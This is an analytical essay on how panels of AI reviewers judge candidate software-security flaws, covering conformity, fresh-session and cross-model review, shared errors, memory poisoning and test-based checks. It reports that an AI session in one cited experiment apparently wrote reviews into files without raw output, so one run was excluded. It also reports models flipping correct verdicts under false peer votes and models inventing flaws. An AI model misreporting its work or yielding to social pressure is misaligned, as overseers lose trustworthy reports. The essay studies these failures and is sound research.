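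However, Brown and colleagues found that condemning the work was usually more persuasive than praising it, except for bug fixes. A reviewer's instructions also matter, since asking a model to refute a report encourages it to reject the report. None of these experiments tried to persuade reviewers both that a suspected flaw was real and that it wasn't, so the same asymmetry may not hold for suspected flaws.

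### Newer models and other people's verdicts

Models vary widely in how far they follow false votes, and newer ones are not always more resistant. Hu and Qu ran a smaller version of their test on four OpenAI models, with about 40 harmless items for each model and dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every verdict it could, and GPT-4o mini changed 78% to 95%, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1 mini changed only 8% to 20%, but the later GPT-5.4 mini changed 12% to 58%.

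Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested current models with a milder cue. Each judge compared two answers to a question, and the prompt claimed that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse one. Lukassen and colleagues first measured how often a judge changed its verdict when given the same prompt twice. They counted a judge as biased only if the cue clearly changed at least five more verdicts per hundred than repeating the prompt did. By this standard, the claimed majority biased none of the five language models from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

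A claimed majority biased five of eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. Their developers market them as a cheap replacement for ordinary AI judges. Beyond the verdicts that changed by chance, the claimed majority changed 6 in 100 verdicts by the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and 26 and 27 in 100 by two decision models built on it. An operator who switches to such a model to save money may therefore benefit more from hiding earlier verdicts.

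The result for the language models is encouraging, but an anonymous percentage is a weak form of pressure. Brown and colleagues swayed even Claude Opus 4.7 by inventing a confident expert. The two experiments used different models, tasks and cues, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results reflects progress.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested a different kind of earlier verdict, the recorded outcomes of similar past cases. Models saw these cases before deciding whether to approve requests under written rules. The paper reports that four of seven models followed the outcomes of very similar cases. One of the four, a DeepSeek model, did so even after being told not to rely on them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the outcomes, and GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes moved away from them.

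The past cases influenced the models even with the recorded outcomes removed. All six Claude and GPT models approved requests less often after seeing cases whose facts called for approval than after seeing cases whose facts called for denial. This looks like a contrast effect, in which a request seems weaker next to a strong one. If it also occurs with suspected flaws, a reviewer should see them one at a time, even if the operator has removed every verdict.

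The same information can also shift different models' ratings in opposite directions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had models rate the same answers with and without six peers' statements about the question. Seeing the statements tended to raise Mistral 7B's ratings when the peers were right and lower them when the peers were wrong. The pattern was reversed for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and two other models. The answer being rated could agree or disagree with the peers, so these shifts don't show whether the judges were following the peers. But they do mean an operator can't correct for the effect of visible opinions by adjusting every judge's score in the same way.

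The four open-weight models were not good judges even when they judged blind. They agreed only weakly, scoring 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When Guerra and colleagues supplied the correct answer, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60, more than doubling the gap. A reviewer of a suspected flaw rarely has a correct answer to compare with, so a test result is very useful.

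### Reviewing one's own work in a fresh session

A fresh session omits the other reviewers' verdicts and, if the same model wrote the work, the conversation in which it did so. Omitting that conversation may help, because language models often correct an error in someone else's text but overlook the same error in their own.

In *Cross-Context Review* (March 2026), Song reported an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then deliberately planted in each of the 30 pieces, for a total of 150. The same model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

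| Type of review | What the reviewer saw | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | The work and the original request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Repeated review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

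The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session clearly beat a single review in the same session, with a *p*-value of 0.008, but that test used only the first run. That version also stated that the ranking held in all three runs, but the fresh session ranked highest only in the first run.

Song later corrected the paper after finding that the session that ran the experiment had copied the reviews into structured files without keeping the models' raw output. For the third run of same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that the run's reviews were genuine and unedited, and excluded it. The other runs of this experiment also lack raw output, so nobody can verify them either.

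In the corrected analysis, which excludes the suspect run, the fresh session leads a single same-session review by 28.6% to 27.1%, which is not significant (*p* = 0.26). The lead would still be significant if that run were included. Agarwal's April paper had cited the original *p*-value of 0.008 as direct support for the design of Refute-or-Promote, and that support is now much weaker.

The fresh session's advantage over a repeated review in the same session remained significant after the correction (*p* = 0.004). But the comparison wasn't entirely fair. According to prompts that Song published later, the second review was instructed to concentrate on points that the first had not mentioned. A reviewer that had already reported the easiest errors would score lower if it followed this instruction. The fresh-session reviews were also in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean,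 and the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions. This probably put the English reviews at a disadvantage, although the model may also have reasoned better in English.

The experiment suggests that someone who wants a second review should probably start a new session for it, but there is no good evidence that a fresh session beats a single review in the old one. Even in the best condition, reviewers found only about 1.4 of the five errors planted in each piece of work. Their task also differed from judging a candidate, because they had to find errors without anyone pointing to them.

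### Adding a different model

In October, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested cross-family review on the same 30 pieces of work by adding reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Including the earlier reviews, there were 900 sessions in ten conditions.

Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of planted errors both found by the number at least one found. Two reviews by the same model under the same conditions overlapped by 52% to 62% on average. Claude's fresh-session reviews overlapped with GPT-5.4's by 46% and with Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 37%, so changing the model changed which errors the reviews found.

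Changing only the session had no such effect. Claude's fresh-session reviews overlapped with its same-session reviews by 60%, even more than they overlapped with one another. If the conversation had caused Claude's blind spots, reviews in fresh sessions should have found different errors. These figures are descriptive and come from records that no one can fully verify, but they suggest that the blind spots come from the model.

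In the main comparison, two reviewers saw only the work, and a planted error counted as found if at least one of them caught it. One Claude reviewer and one GPT-5.4 reviewer found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%) between them, while two Claude reviewers found 64 (42.7%). The difference was significant (*p* = 0.006).

The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from its different perspective. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews combined. It is fairer to compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work for which Song had complete records, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.18). To separate the effect of skill from that of a different perspective, an experiment would need models that are equally good at the task and review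 each other's work.

The errors that the two models missed were not independent either. Claude's review found 37.3% of the planted errors and GPT-5.4's found 42.7%. If each had found errors independently of the other, together they would have found

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 ≈ 64%,

compared with the 56.7% that they did find. Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total by only 1.3 points. Song also repeated the comparison with older, publicly available reviews from another test, and the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than two reviews by one model, which was within chance.

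Results also varied by type of work. Claude's fresh-session reviews had a higher F1 score than any other model's on the code, but every other model did better than Claude on the documents. Song did not test these differences for significance. They still call for caution about security review, because most of GPT-5.4's apparent advantage came from work other than code.

A different model also makes mistakes of its own. Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' false findings to the reviewer's own training. These were usually reports that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer's training could also lead it to reject a genuine flaw.

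In a small security audit, three models examined two C libraries from the standpoints of an attacker, a defender and a designer. Different models with the same standpoint shared 15% of their findings on average, while the same model with different standpoints shared 23%. This suggests that changing the instructions can produce some of the variety that comes from changing the model. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and reviewers that produce false findings at random would also share few of them.

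### Shared failures outside review panels

Agents that carry out tasks can fail together in the same way. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents broke the rules of the same assignment. When both agents were copies of one model and the first handed its work to the second, both failed on 36.3% of assignments, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Both failed on 90% of the assignments where at least one did.

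The handover could explain some of this, since a bad start makes the second agent's job harder. But the failures were also strongly associated in designs close to cold-start review, where the agents worked separately and never saw each other's output.

Using two different models weakened the association without removing it. The association was weakest between separate agents from different vendors, but even there, the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times higher when the other failed. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a companion paper, reports that in the main comparison, changing the model reduced the association but changing only the vendor did not. An operator should therefore choose a second reviewer by measuring which errors it shares with the first, rather than relying on a difference in vendor.

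*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found an even closer match between judges of different kinds. It examined cases in which a typed decision model called Jev had confidently given the wrong mark. Ordinary language models repeated Jev's mark in 242 of 252 verdicts on these cases. Some of the marks labelled correct may have been wrong, since labelling mistakes are likely where every judge contradicts the label. If the labels were right, though, passing Jev's most confident verdicts to a language model would have caught almost none of the errors.

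### Who sees what in Refute-or-Promote

Agarwal's pipeline combines blind review with a second model family and instructions to disagree. It also deliberately varies how much each reviewer knows. In the first two stages, some agents argue that a candidate flaw is real while others try to refute it.

| Stage | Agents arguing for the flaw | Agents trying to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A | One | Two, which see only the claim |
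| B | Two: one with a full summary of the work so far and one that starts cold | Three: one with the full summary, one with only the claim, and a stronger model with a selective summary |
| C | A practical test, followed by a review of severity | |
| D | None | At least one model from another family, which sees a short summary and where to look in the code |

At Stage A, the agents trying to refute a candidate don't see the argument in its favour, so they can't adopt that argument's assumptions. A single refutation based on the code stops the candidate, because a majority vote would let several reviewers with the same misunderstanding overrule the one that noticed it. Agarwal also gives more weight to a cold-start agent's disagreement than to agreement among agents that have read the full summary.

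The pipeline rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Stage D rejected about five, or 3% of the candidates, after they had passed every earlier stage. If the pipeline had accepted these along with the 36 it did accept, about one report in eight would have been false. In the campaign on the library libfuse, the model from another family also found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first family had approved, and three bugs that the first family had missed.

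These numbers are rough. Agarwal estimated the share rejected at each stage afterwards, and the shares for Stages A and B leave only about one rejection for the two later stages combined. Agarwal never ran the pipeline with one stage removed, so the results can't show whether Stage D succeeded because it used another model family or because it was one more attempt at refutation.

### The wolfSSL and lcms2 cases

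The clearest success Agarwal attributes to a cold start came from wolfSSL, a cryptographic library. The campaign examined how the library wipes private keys from memory for ML-DSA, a digital signature method. Three agents all misread the byte order given in the same passage of a specification. A reviewer that started cold then noticed the mistake.

This reviewer differed from the agents it corrected in three ways: it started cold, it was a more capable model, and it was instructed to refute the finding. Any of these could explain the correction. Capability alone was not enough in the OpenSSL case, where the senior-tier arbiter was also wrong. But that arbiter was judging a different problem, so its error doesn't show which difference mattered for wolfSSL.

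It isn't clear whether the three agents influenced one another. Agarwal calls them independent but also says that their consensus spread the mistake. If they worked separately, they made the same error without seeing one another's verdicts. Blind review would then have failed, and a different kind of reviewer would have corrected the error. A useful follow-up would give the passage to several more cold-start sessions of the original model. If most of them also misread it, the correction was due to the stronger model or the instruction to refute.

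Reviewers instructed to refute can also make the opposite error and unanimously reject a real flaw. They did this with a flaw in the image-colour library lcms2, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Agarwal then asked another agent to search for other dimensions that would trigger the flaw. It found a 4.8-kilobyte file that did, and the flaw received an official identifier, CVE-2026-41254. Hiding the verdicts would not have produced that file, because someone had to search for it.

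A more recent pipeline, *Veritas* (2026), looks for faults in the programs that mark AI agents' work. One model proposes findings, and a second, again working blind, tries to refute each one using only the finding and the source code. In an audit of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, 715 findings cited code that existed, and 158 of them survived this review. The pipeline then tested surviving findings against the real marking program where it could, and confirmed faults in 27 of the 82 tasks. It did not test the 557 rejected findings, so it would have missed any real fault among them, as nearly happened with the lcms2 flaw.

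## Where a shared error can enter after verdicts are hidden

Reviewers who can't see one another's verdicts still read the same claim and the same selected evidence, and sometimes the same lessons from earlier rounds. At the end, someone reads all their verdicts together. A mistake at any of these points can affect the whole panel's result. Blind review keeps reviewers from seeing one another's verdicts, but those verdicts can still sway the person who decides if the panel is unanimous, and can influence later rounds if the lessons repeat them. Hiding verdicts also doesn't correct errors in the claim or the evidence, which exist before the first reviewer starts.

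### The claim that every reviewer reads

Blind review hides reviewers' opinions from one another, but every reviewer still reads the claim from the session that proposed the candidate, often with a severity score attached.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how such assertions affect code review. Six models reviewed 247 files with a known flaw and 250 in which developers had fixed one. Some prompts were neutral, while others suggested or asserted either that the file had a flaw or that it had none.

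Asserting that a file was flawed made little difference to most of the models, because five of the six already flagged at least 88% of the repaired files with the neutral prompt. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, flagged 68%, and the assertion raised this to 82%. Asserting that the file was sound had a much larger effect. GPT-4o-mini's detection of real flaws fell from 97% to 4%, though Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 96% to 89%.

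These results suggest that models that already flag almost everything would endorse many false candidates whatever the wording. They don't show that a stated claim is harmless, since these models' flagging rates have little room to rise. The rates somewhat overstate the problem, though, because a quarter of the 240 flags the researchers checked on repaired files pointed to other, genuine bugs.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function either safe or vulnerable. Six of the eight flagged more C and C++ functions when the label was "vulnerable" than when it was "safe". Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 32 points more of the repaired ones, so the label made it flag more functions without helping it tell the two kinds apart. GPT-5.2 and Mistral Small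 3 flagged fewer functions when the label was "vulnerable". Part of each difference comes from the "safe" label, so the differences overstate the effect of the "vulnerable" label alone.

A specific claim may do less harm than a bare label. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models functions from before and after a security fix, with notes on the checks in the code. In one condition, the notes falsely said that a repaired function lacked a check. DeepSeek's chat model judged 79% of these functions correctly, compared with 67% when the notes truthfully listed the check. The false alarm apparently directed the model to the relevant part of the code, where it found the check. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any model tested.

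The OpenSSL candidate was also specific, and it still misled ten reviewers. But its false step was about what an altered message would contain after decryption. No single line of code settles that, so even a reviewer who went to the right function would have had to work through the attack.

Reviewers usually share instructions too. Shahriar and colleagues asked the same eight models either to verify that code followed security guidelines or to identify potential violations. All eight flagged more code when asked for violations, by 6 to 30 points on vulnerable functions and 8 to 30 points on repaired ones. The wording of the instructions matters more for a panel than the label does, because it moved every model in the same direction. An operator can counter this shared bias by telling some reviewers to argue for the candidate and others to refute it, as Agarwal's pipeline does. Removing the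 severity score and splitting the claim into steps that reviewers can check one at a time should also help.

A false claim is already wrong when the proposing session writes it down, so hiding the verdicts does not relocate the error. The only question is whether the reviewers notice it.

### Searching without a claim

A reviewer who searches the code without reading the claim can't be anchored by it, and models that search this way report very different issues. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by Echo, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the result. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same versions of three open-source projects with the same tools. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing duplicates, false positives and other unsuitable reports. One of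 these issues was found by all three models, 20 were each found by two, and the other 100 were each found by only one.

The results differ when someone tells the models where to look. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a test in which AISLE, another vendor, took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small open-weight models. They recovered much of the same analysis. Models therefore seem to agree much more about code they are given than about which code deserves attention.

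A flaw that two models find separately is better supported than one that a second model only endorses after reading the first model's report. If the second model hasn't read the report, it can't have picked up the flaw from it. The two could still share a misconception, but they would also have had to apply it in the same place.

However, requiring such a rediscovery would have discarded 100 of the 121 valid issues (83%) in Echo's test. The small overlap may also reflect incomplete searching more than independent judgement, because a model that examines only part of a large project will miss most of what another model finds. Mitchell reports no repeat runs by a single model, which would show how much of the difference comes from chance. Echo also removed false positives before counting, so its figures don't show how often two models invent the same flaw.

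### Evidence that someone else selected

Before a reviewer starts, someone has usually chosen which code it will see and how to summarize the rest. If those choices are wrong, all the reviewers work from the same mistake. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that a large vote margin can then reflect a single error. For example, Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panels never communicated but misread the same ambiguous sheet.

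Liu and Gao measured the effect of false reassurance in shared notes. For functions with a real flaw, they replaced true notes with false ones stating that the missing check existed. DeepSeek's chat model then found 64% of the flaws, compared with 75% when it had true notes about the same operations. Four of seven other models dropped by 13 to 19 percentage points. The models could have refuted the false notes by reading the function. One note, for example, cited a line that only returned an error code. The models disputed false reassurances far less often than false alarms.

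False reassurance makes a panel more likely to reject a real flaw, which is the opposite of the OpenSSL mistake. It had little effect on some of the models, but two of those flagged so many functions that they found most of the flaws regardless of the notes.

Selecting code can mislead reviewers in the other direction by implying that there is a flaw to find. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports a test on code from the FreeBSD operating system. Every model recognised the original flaw, but GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 also called the repaired version vulnerable in every run and invented reasons. Only GPT-OSS-120b and, to some extent, Qwen3-32B recognised it as safe. A unanimous verdict from the first three would not have shown whether the flaw was there, because they gave the same answer either way. But selection may not have been the cause, since the models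 in Alexopoulos and colleagues' study also flagged most repaired code when given whole files and a neutral prompt.

A summary can also reveal a hidden verdict. Shahriar and colleagues tested this by mentioning only that code had or hadn't passed its pre-merge security checks. For most models, the gap between the two versions was smaller than with an explicit label, but it didn't disappear. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 13 percentage points more of the repaired functions when told they had failed the checks. A sentence such as "two earlier agents confirmed that an attacker can reach this code" would presumably have a similar effect. "Relocated" is accurate in that case, because the verdict has moved from the list of votes to the background material, whereas a wrong fact or a badly chosen extract is an error that was there from the start.

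Telling a model to be sceptical of the evidence isn't a reliable remedy. The instruction that worked best on Liu and Gao's first set of functions failed on new ones. They had more success when a separate session checked each note against the code and the reviewer then saw which notes had failed. On 300 unseen pairs of functions, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's chat model under false reassurance by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. An operator could check every factual sentence in a summary the same way, though this would take more sessions.

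### The person or session that combines the verdicts

Even when a pipeline keeps its reviewers separate, someone eventually sees all the verdicts. In Agarwal's pipeline, an AI session called the orchestrator weighs the arguments on both sides and moves candidates between stages, and a human examines findings that are ready for disclosure. Ten matching verdicts could influence either of them, just as nine could influence a tenth reviewer.

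In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to panels of AI advisers. Participants made 50 yes-or-no predictions about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. For each one, they recorded an answer, read the advice and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer was right and most of a three-adviser panel was wrong.

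| Task | Kept the right answer when all three advisers were wrong | Kept it when one adviser was right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 32% | 65% |

One dissenter made a large difference, as in Asch's experiments. But whether the advisers agreed depended on chance and the material, so participants may also have felt least sure about the cases that all three got wrong. Following a unanimous panel was also often sensible, because the advisers were more accurate when they agreed.

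Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed that second justification in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from GPT-5.1. Some participants also saw two further assessments, one based only on photographs and the other only on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two assessments agreed. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge whether to trust the advice.

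Participants trusted the overall advice more when they could see that the two assessments agreed. They overrode 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall advice, and followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. The assessments came from separate calls to one model, so they closely resemble cold-start reviewers. However, the results for wrong advice rest on only eight cars of each kind, and the participants were not professional car dealers.

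People with firmer grounds for their own answer may be better at resisting a wrong AI answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering quiz questions with two AI helpers. Teams with a correct first answer switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, though this rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on the wrong one. A player who knows an answer has a reason to ignore the AIs, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were guessing from a short profile. A developer who can follow the cryptography is more like the quiz player, but one who relies on AI reviewers because the code is unfamiliar is more like those participants.

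An AI session in this position could do worse. In Hu and Qu's tests, two small models changed nearly all their correct verdicts after six false votes.

Blind review keeps the reviewers' verdicts from influencing one another, but it relocates that influence to the final judge, who sees all the verdicts together. The reviewers' original mistake may come from elsewhere, but seeing their verdicts can stop the judge from correcting it.

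Asking the person in charge to reach a verdict first isn't enough, since Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did so and still abandoned most of their correct answers when a unanimous panel disagreed. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, but anyone who worked out the rule would infer agreement whenever the assessments weren't shown. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the points where the agents' reasoning diverges instead of counting answers. That could help a minority with a good argument prevail, but there are no such points to examine when ten reviewers have all reasoned the same way.

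Two other measures seem more promising for a unanimous panel. The operator can list each distinct argument once, as a Delphi facilitator can, which would show when ten endorsements rest on one argument. The operator can also tell the person in charge how often the panel's unanimous verdicts have been wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were better at telling good advice from bad when they knew how likely the advice was to be correct.

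### Lessons from earlier rounds

Pipelines that run for weeks usually use earlier results to guide later work. In Agarwal's pipeline, after the first few candidates were reviewed, the sessions hunting for flaws received a record of which had survived, which had failed and why, so later hunts could follow the successful patterns and avoid the failed ones. For wolfSSL, Agarwal also reused about 30 of the 56 rules from the OpenSSL work.

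Passing lessons from earlier decisions to later hunters saves work if those decisions were right. But if the reviewers wrongly rejected a real flaw, the lesson steers hunters away from similar flaws, and if they endorsed a false one, hunters look for more like it. A reviewer in a fresh session never sees the earlier verdict but still judges candidates that the verdict helped select.

No experiment has followed a wrong verdict through a review pipeline in this way, but several have studied agents that store lessons while doing other tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a problem they call error reproduction. An agent draws a mistaken rule from its past work, acts on it, and then draws the same rule again from the record of that work. The records that the rule helped to shape remain even if the rule is deleted.

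The study tested three models on household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. Some agents could consult only records of earlier attempts, while others could also consult rules drawn from those records. Adding the rules lowered the success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. With Llama 4 Scout, it fell from 42% to 33% on the household tasks and from 20% to 7% on the science exercises. In all nine combinations, agents did better than with records alone when they kept the records, wrote new guidance for a task when needed and discarded it afterward. Stored rules can therefore do harm, but the evidence that errors reproduce themselves is weaker because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

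*MemDoctor* (2026) shows why such errors are hard to find. In its experiments, planting false values in an agent's memory raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points. The agent cited the false record in 97% of those answers, and 80% of the false values were still in memory at the end. When asked to diagnose the fault without feedback, the model reported no fault in two thirds of cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the fault to how it had answered, because the record seemed to support the answer. A reviewer's verdict could look equally well supported if it cites a rule from an earlier campaign.

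The simplest precaution is to keep the cases themselves. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents allowed to choose what to do with past episodes mostly preserved them, and did better than agents forced to condense them into lessons. Agarwal kept the incident behind each rule as evidence, so someone can check whether the rule follows from it. It would also help to record whether a test or only a panel's opinion settled the incident. A lesson based on opinion carries the old verdict into a new round, so blind review has again moved the verdict's influence to a different place. Its influence there is arguably worse, because a verdict on one candidate can now affect many.

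### How volume turns a rare error into a regular one

Even a panel that is seldom unanimously wrong will produce many unanimous errors if it judges enough candidates. Suppose that a pipeline produces 200 candidates, of which 40 are real flaws. Ten blind reviewers unanimously endorse 3% of the false ones, the rate in the earlier example with a few very deceptive candidates. They unanimously endorse 35% of the real ones, which is what happens if each reviewer independently endorses 90% of them (0.9^10 ≈ 35%). The unanimous endorsements then consist of

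0.35 × 40 = 14 real flaws and 0.03 × 160 = 4.8 false ones.

About a quarter of them (4.8 out of 18.8) are false, although the panel is unanimously wrong about only 3% of the false candidates.

The result depends heavily on what share of the candidates are real. Agarwal notes that the confirmed share of reports to curl's bug bounty fell below 5% before the project closed the program. By contrast, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of findings were false when the security company Palo Alto Networks ran recent models on its own products. The same panel would give these results at the two extremes.

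| Real flaws among 200 candidates | Real flaws unanimously endorsed | False candidates unanimously endorsed | Share of unanimous endorsements that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | 3.5 | 5.7 | 62% |
| 40 (20%) | 14 | 4.8 | 26% |
| 140 (70%) | 49 | 1.8 | 4% |

The same verdict from the same reviewers can therefore be more or less trustworthy, depending on what share of the candidates are false. If an operator switched to a cheaper model that proposed more false candidates, the panel's endorsements would become less trustworthy even though the panel hadn't changed. The share can also vary between projects. According to Axios, Daniel Stenberg reported that Claude Mythos had found one low-severity bug in curl, along with several false positives and an issue the project considered insignificant.

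The example is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that reviewers share errors on false candidates but not on real ones. If they all wrongly rejected the same 10% of real flaws, they would unanimously endorse the other 36 of 40, and 12% of the unanimously endorsed reports would be false. There would still be 4.8 false reports, though, and ten times as many candidates of the same quality would produce 48.

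In this case, the reviewers were always prone to these errors, and the number of candidates only determines how often an error reaches a maintainer. The most direct remedy is to give the panel better candidates. The person reading the verdicts also needs to know how many candidates the panel judged and roughly what share of past ones were real, because a list of endorsed findings shows neither.

### When every reviewer rejects a real flaw

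The panel in the lcms2 case made the opposite mistake. The candidate was an integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it) in the function CubeSize(). The reviewers rejected it because they believed triggering it took a 174-megabyte file. Another agent later found a far smaller file that triggered it.

The reviewers shared a false premise, as in the OpenSSL case, but here it was a number that nobody had tried to improve on. They may well have been blind to one another's verdicts. Agarwal describes lcms2 as one of the campaigns that followed the final protocol, in which agents work in parallel in fresh sessions, though some of them read a summary of earlier work. It is unclear from Agarwal's account whether the reviewers got the 174-megabyte figure from that summary, which would make it shared evidence, or each worked it out separately, which would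 make it a shared error of reasoning.

The pipeline had no routine step for reconsidering rejected candidates, so a person had to decide that this one deserved another try. Agarwal suggests automating this by using a fresh session to make the case for every unanimously rejected candidate, but hasn't tested it. Nobody knows how many of the other rejected candidates were real.

Rules that let one reviewer stop a candidate, as at the first stage of Agarwal's pipeline, make it more likely that a real flaw is rejected. If each of two refuters wrongly refutes 10% of real flaws and their errors are independent, the pair will stop 19% of real flaws. If they always err on the same flaws, the pair will stop only 10%. Independent errors make unanimous endorsement of a false candidate less likely, but under a veto rule they cause more real flaws to be rejected.

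Operators can also cause errors by withholding too much. Giving a cold-start reviewer almost nothing is the easiest way to keep other people's conclusions from it, but some candidates can't be judged with so little information. In Agarwal's work on the C++ standard, several agents from one model family confirmed a supposed defect that was a deliberate design decision, recorded only in a list of changes between versions of a paper. The pipeline caught the mistake, but ten cold-start reviewers with only the text of the standard could easily have agreed on it.

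Missing context evidently didn't cause most of the false alarms that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined. In 9% of them, the model had overlooked protection provided by the surrounding software framework, and in 19% it had assumed that an attacker controlled a value. More context might have prevented many of these. But in 40% the model had missed a check in the file it was reading, and in 39% it had made a false statement about what the code did. These shares overlap because a file may contain more than one of these mistakes. Context did help Palo Alto Networks, whose rate of false findings fell as the company trained its model on the environment it was searching.

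Reviewers should therefore receive facts about the project, such as its documentation, change history and what an attacker is assumed to control, without anyone's opinion of the candidate. Facts can't always be separated from opinion, because whoever picks the documents has already judged what matters. Letting each reviewer search the whole repository would avoid a shared selection of documents, though reviewers built on the same model may look in the same places.

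## Checks that can overturn a unanimous verdict

Running the code is the most reliable way to overturn a unanimous verdict, because a program behaves the same way whatever the reviewers believe. But a badly designed test can confirm a false finding, and some candidate findings are hard or impossible to test. Instructing reviewers to refute a candidate, or letting a minority of them block it, helps only if at least one reviewer notices the mistake. Planted errors show how often a panel is wrong, but they can't settle whether a new candidate is real.

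### Running the code

An external check is a test whose result doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal stopped sending maintainers security findings that had no external check. The usual check is a demonstration, a program that triggers the flaw and shows its effect. When a demonstration needed a different platform or more computing power, agents set up cloud machines and ran it there. A candidate with a strong argument but no demonstration could go on to the last review stage only if it was flagged as unconfirmed.

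The check has to be compulsory because models often don't run one when it's optional. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, gave the coding agent Claude Code scientific papers with planted errors, along with tools for running Python and fetching other papers. When asked only for a referee report, the agent wrote no scripts and found 29% of the errors in astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions for checking a paper, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61%, though the instructions also told it what to look for. Even then, it never fetched a cited paper, and it found 27% of the citation errors. A system that had to fetch the papers found 47%. In machine-learning papers, compulsory fetching made no significant difference, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

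A demonstration can also be wrong. In the wolfSSL campaign, one demonstration was supposed to detect the library leaking information about a nonce, a number that a cryptographic operation should use only once. Instead, it confirmed a leak that came from its own computation of the nonce. Agarwal then added a rule that a demonstration must measure the target's behaviour.

A control run should catch this kind of mistake. The operator runs the same demonstration on a version of the library where the suspected fault can't occur, such as one with the suspect code removed. If the demonstration still reports a leak, it is measuring something other than that fault.

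In the earlier example of ten blind reviewers and 200 candidates, the panel unanimously endorsed 14 real flaws and 4.8 false ones, so 26% of its unanimous endorsements were false. Suppose each endorsed flaw must then be demonstrated, and demonstrations succeed for 90% of the real flaws and, by mistake, for 5% of the false ones. Then 12.6 real flaws and 0.24 false ones pass, and the false share falls to about 2%. But the session that writes a demonstration may share the reviewers' assumption. If that made half the demonstrations of false flaws succeed, 2.4 false ones would pass, and the false share would be 16%.

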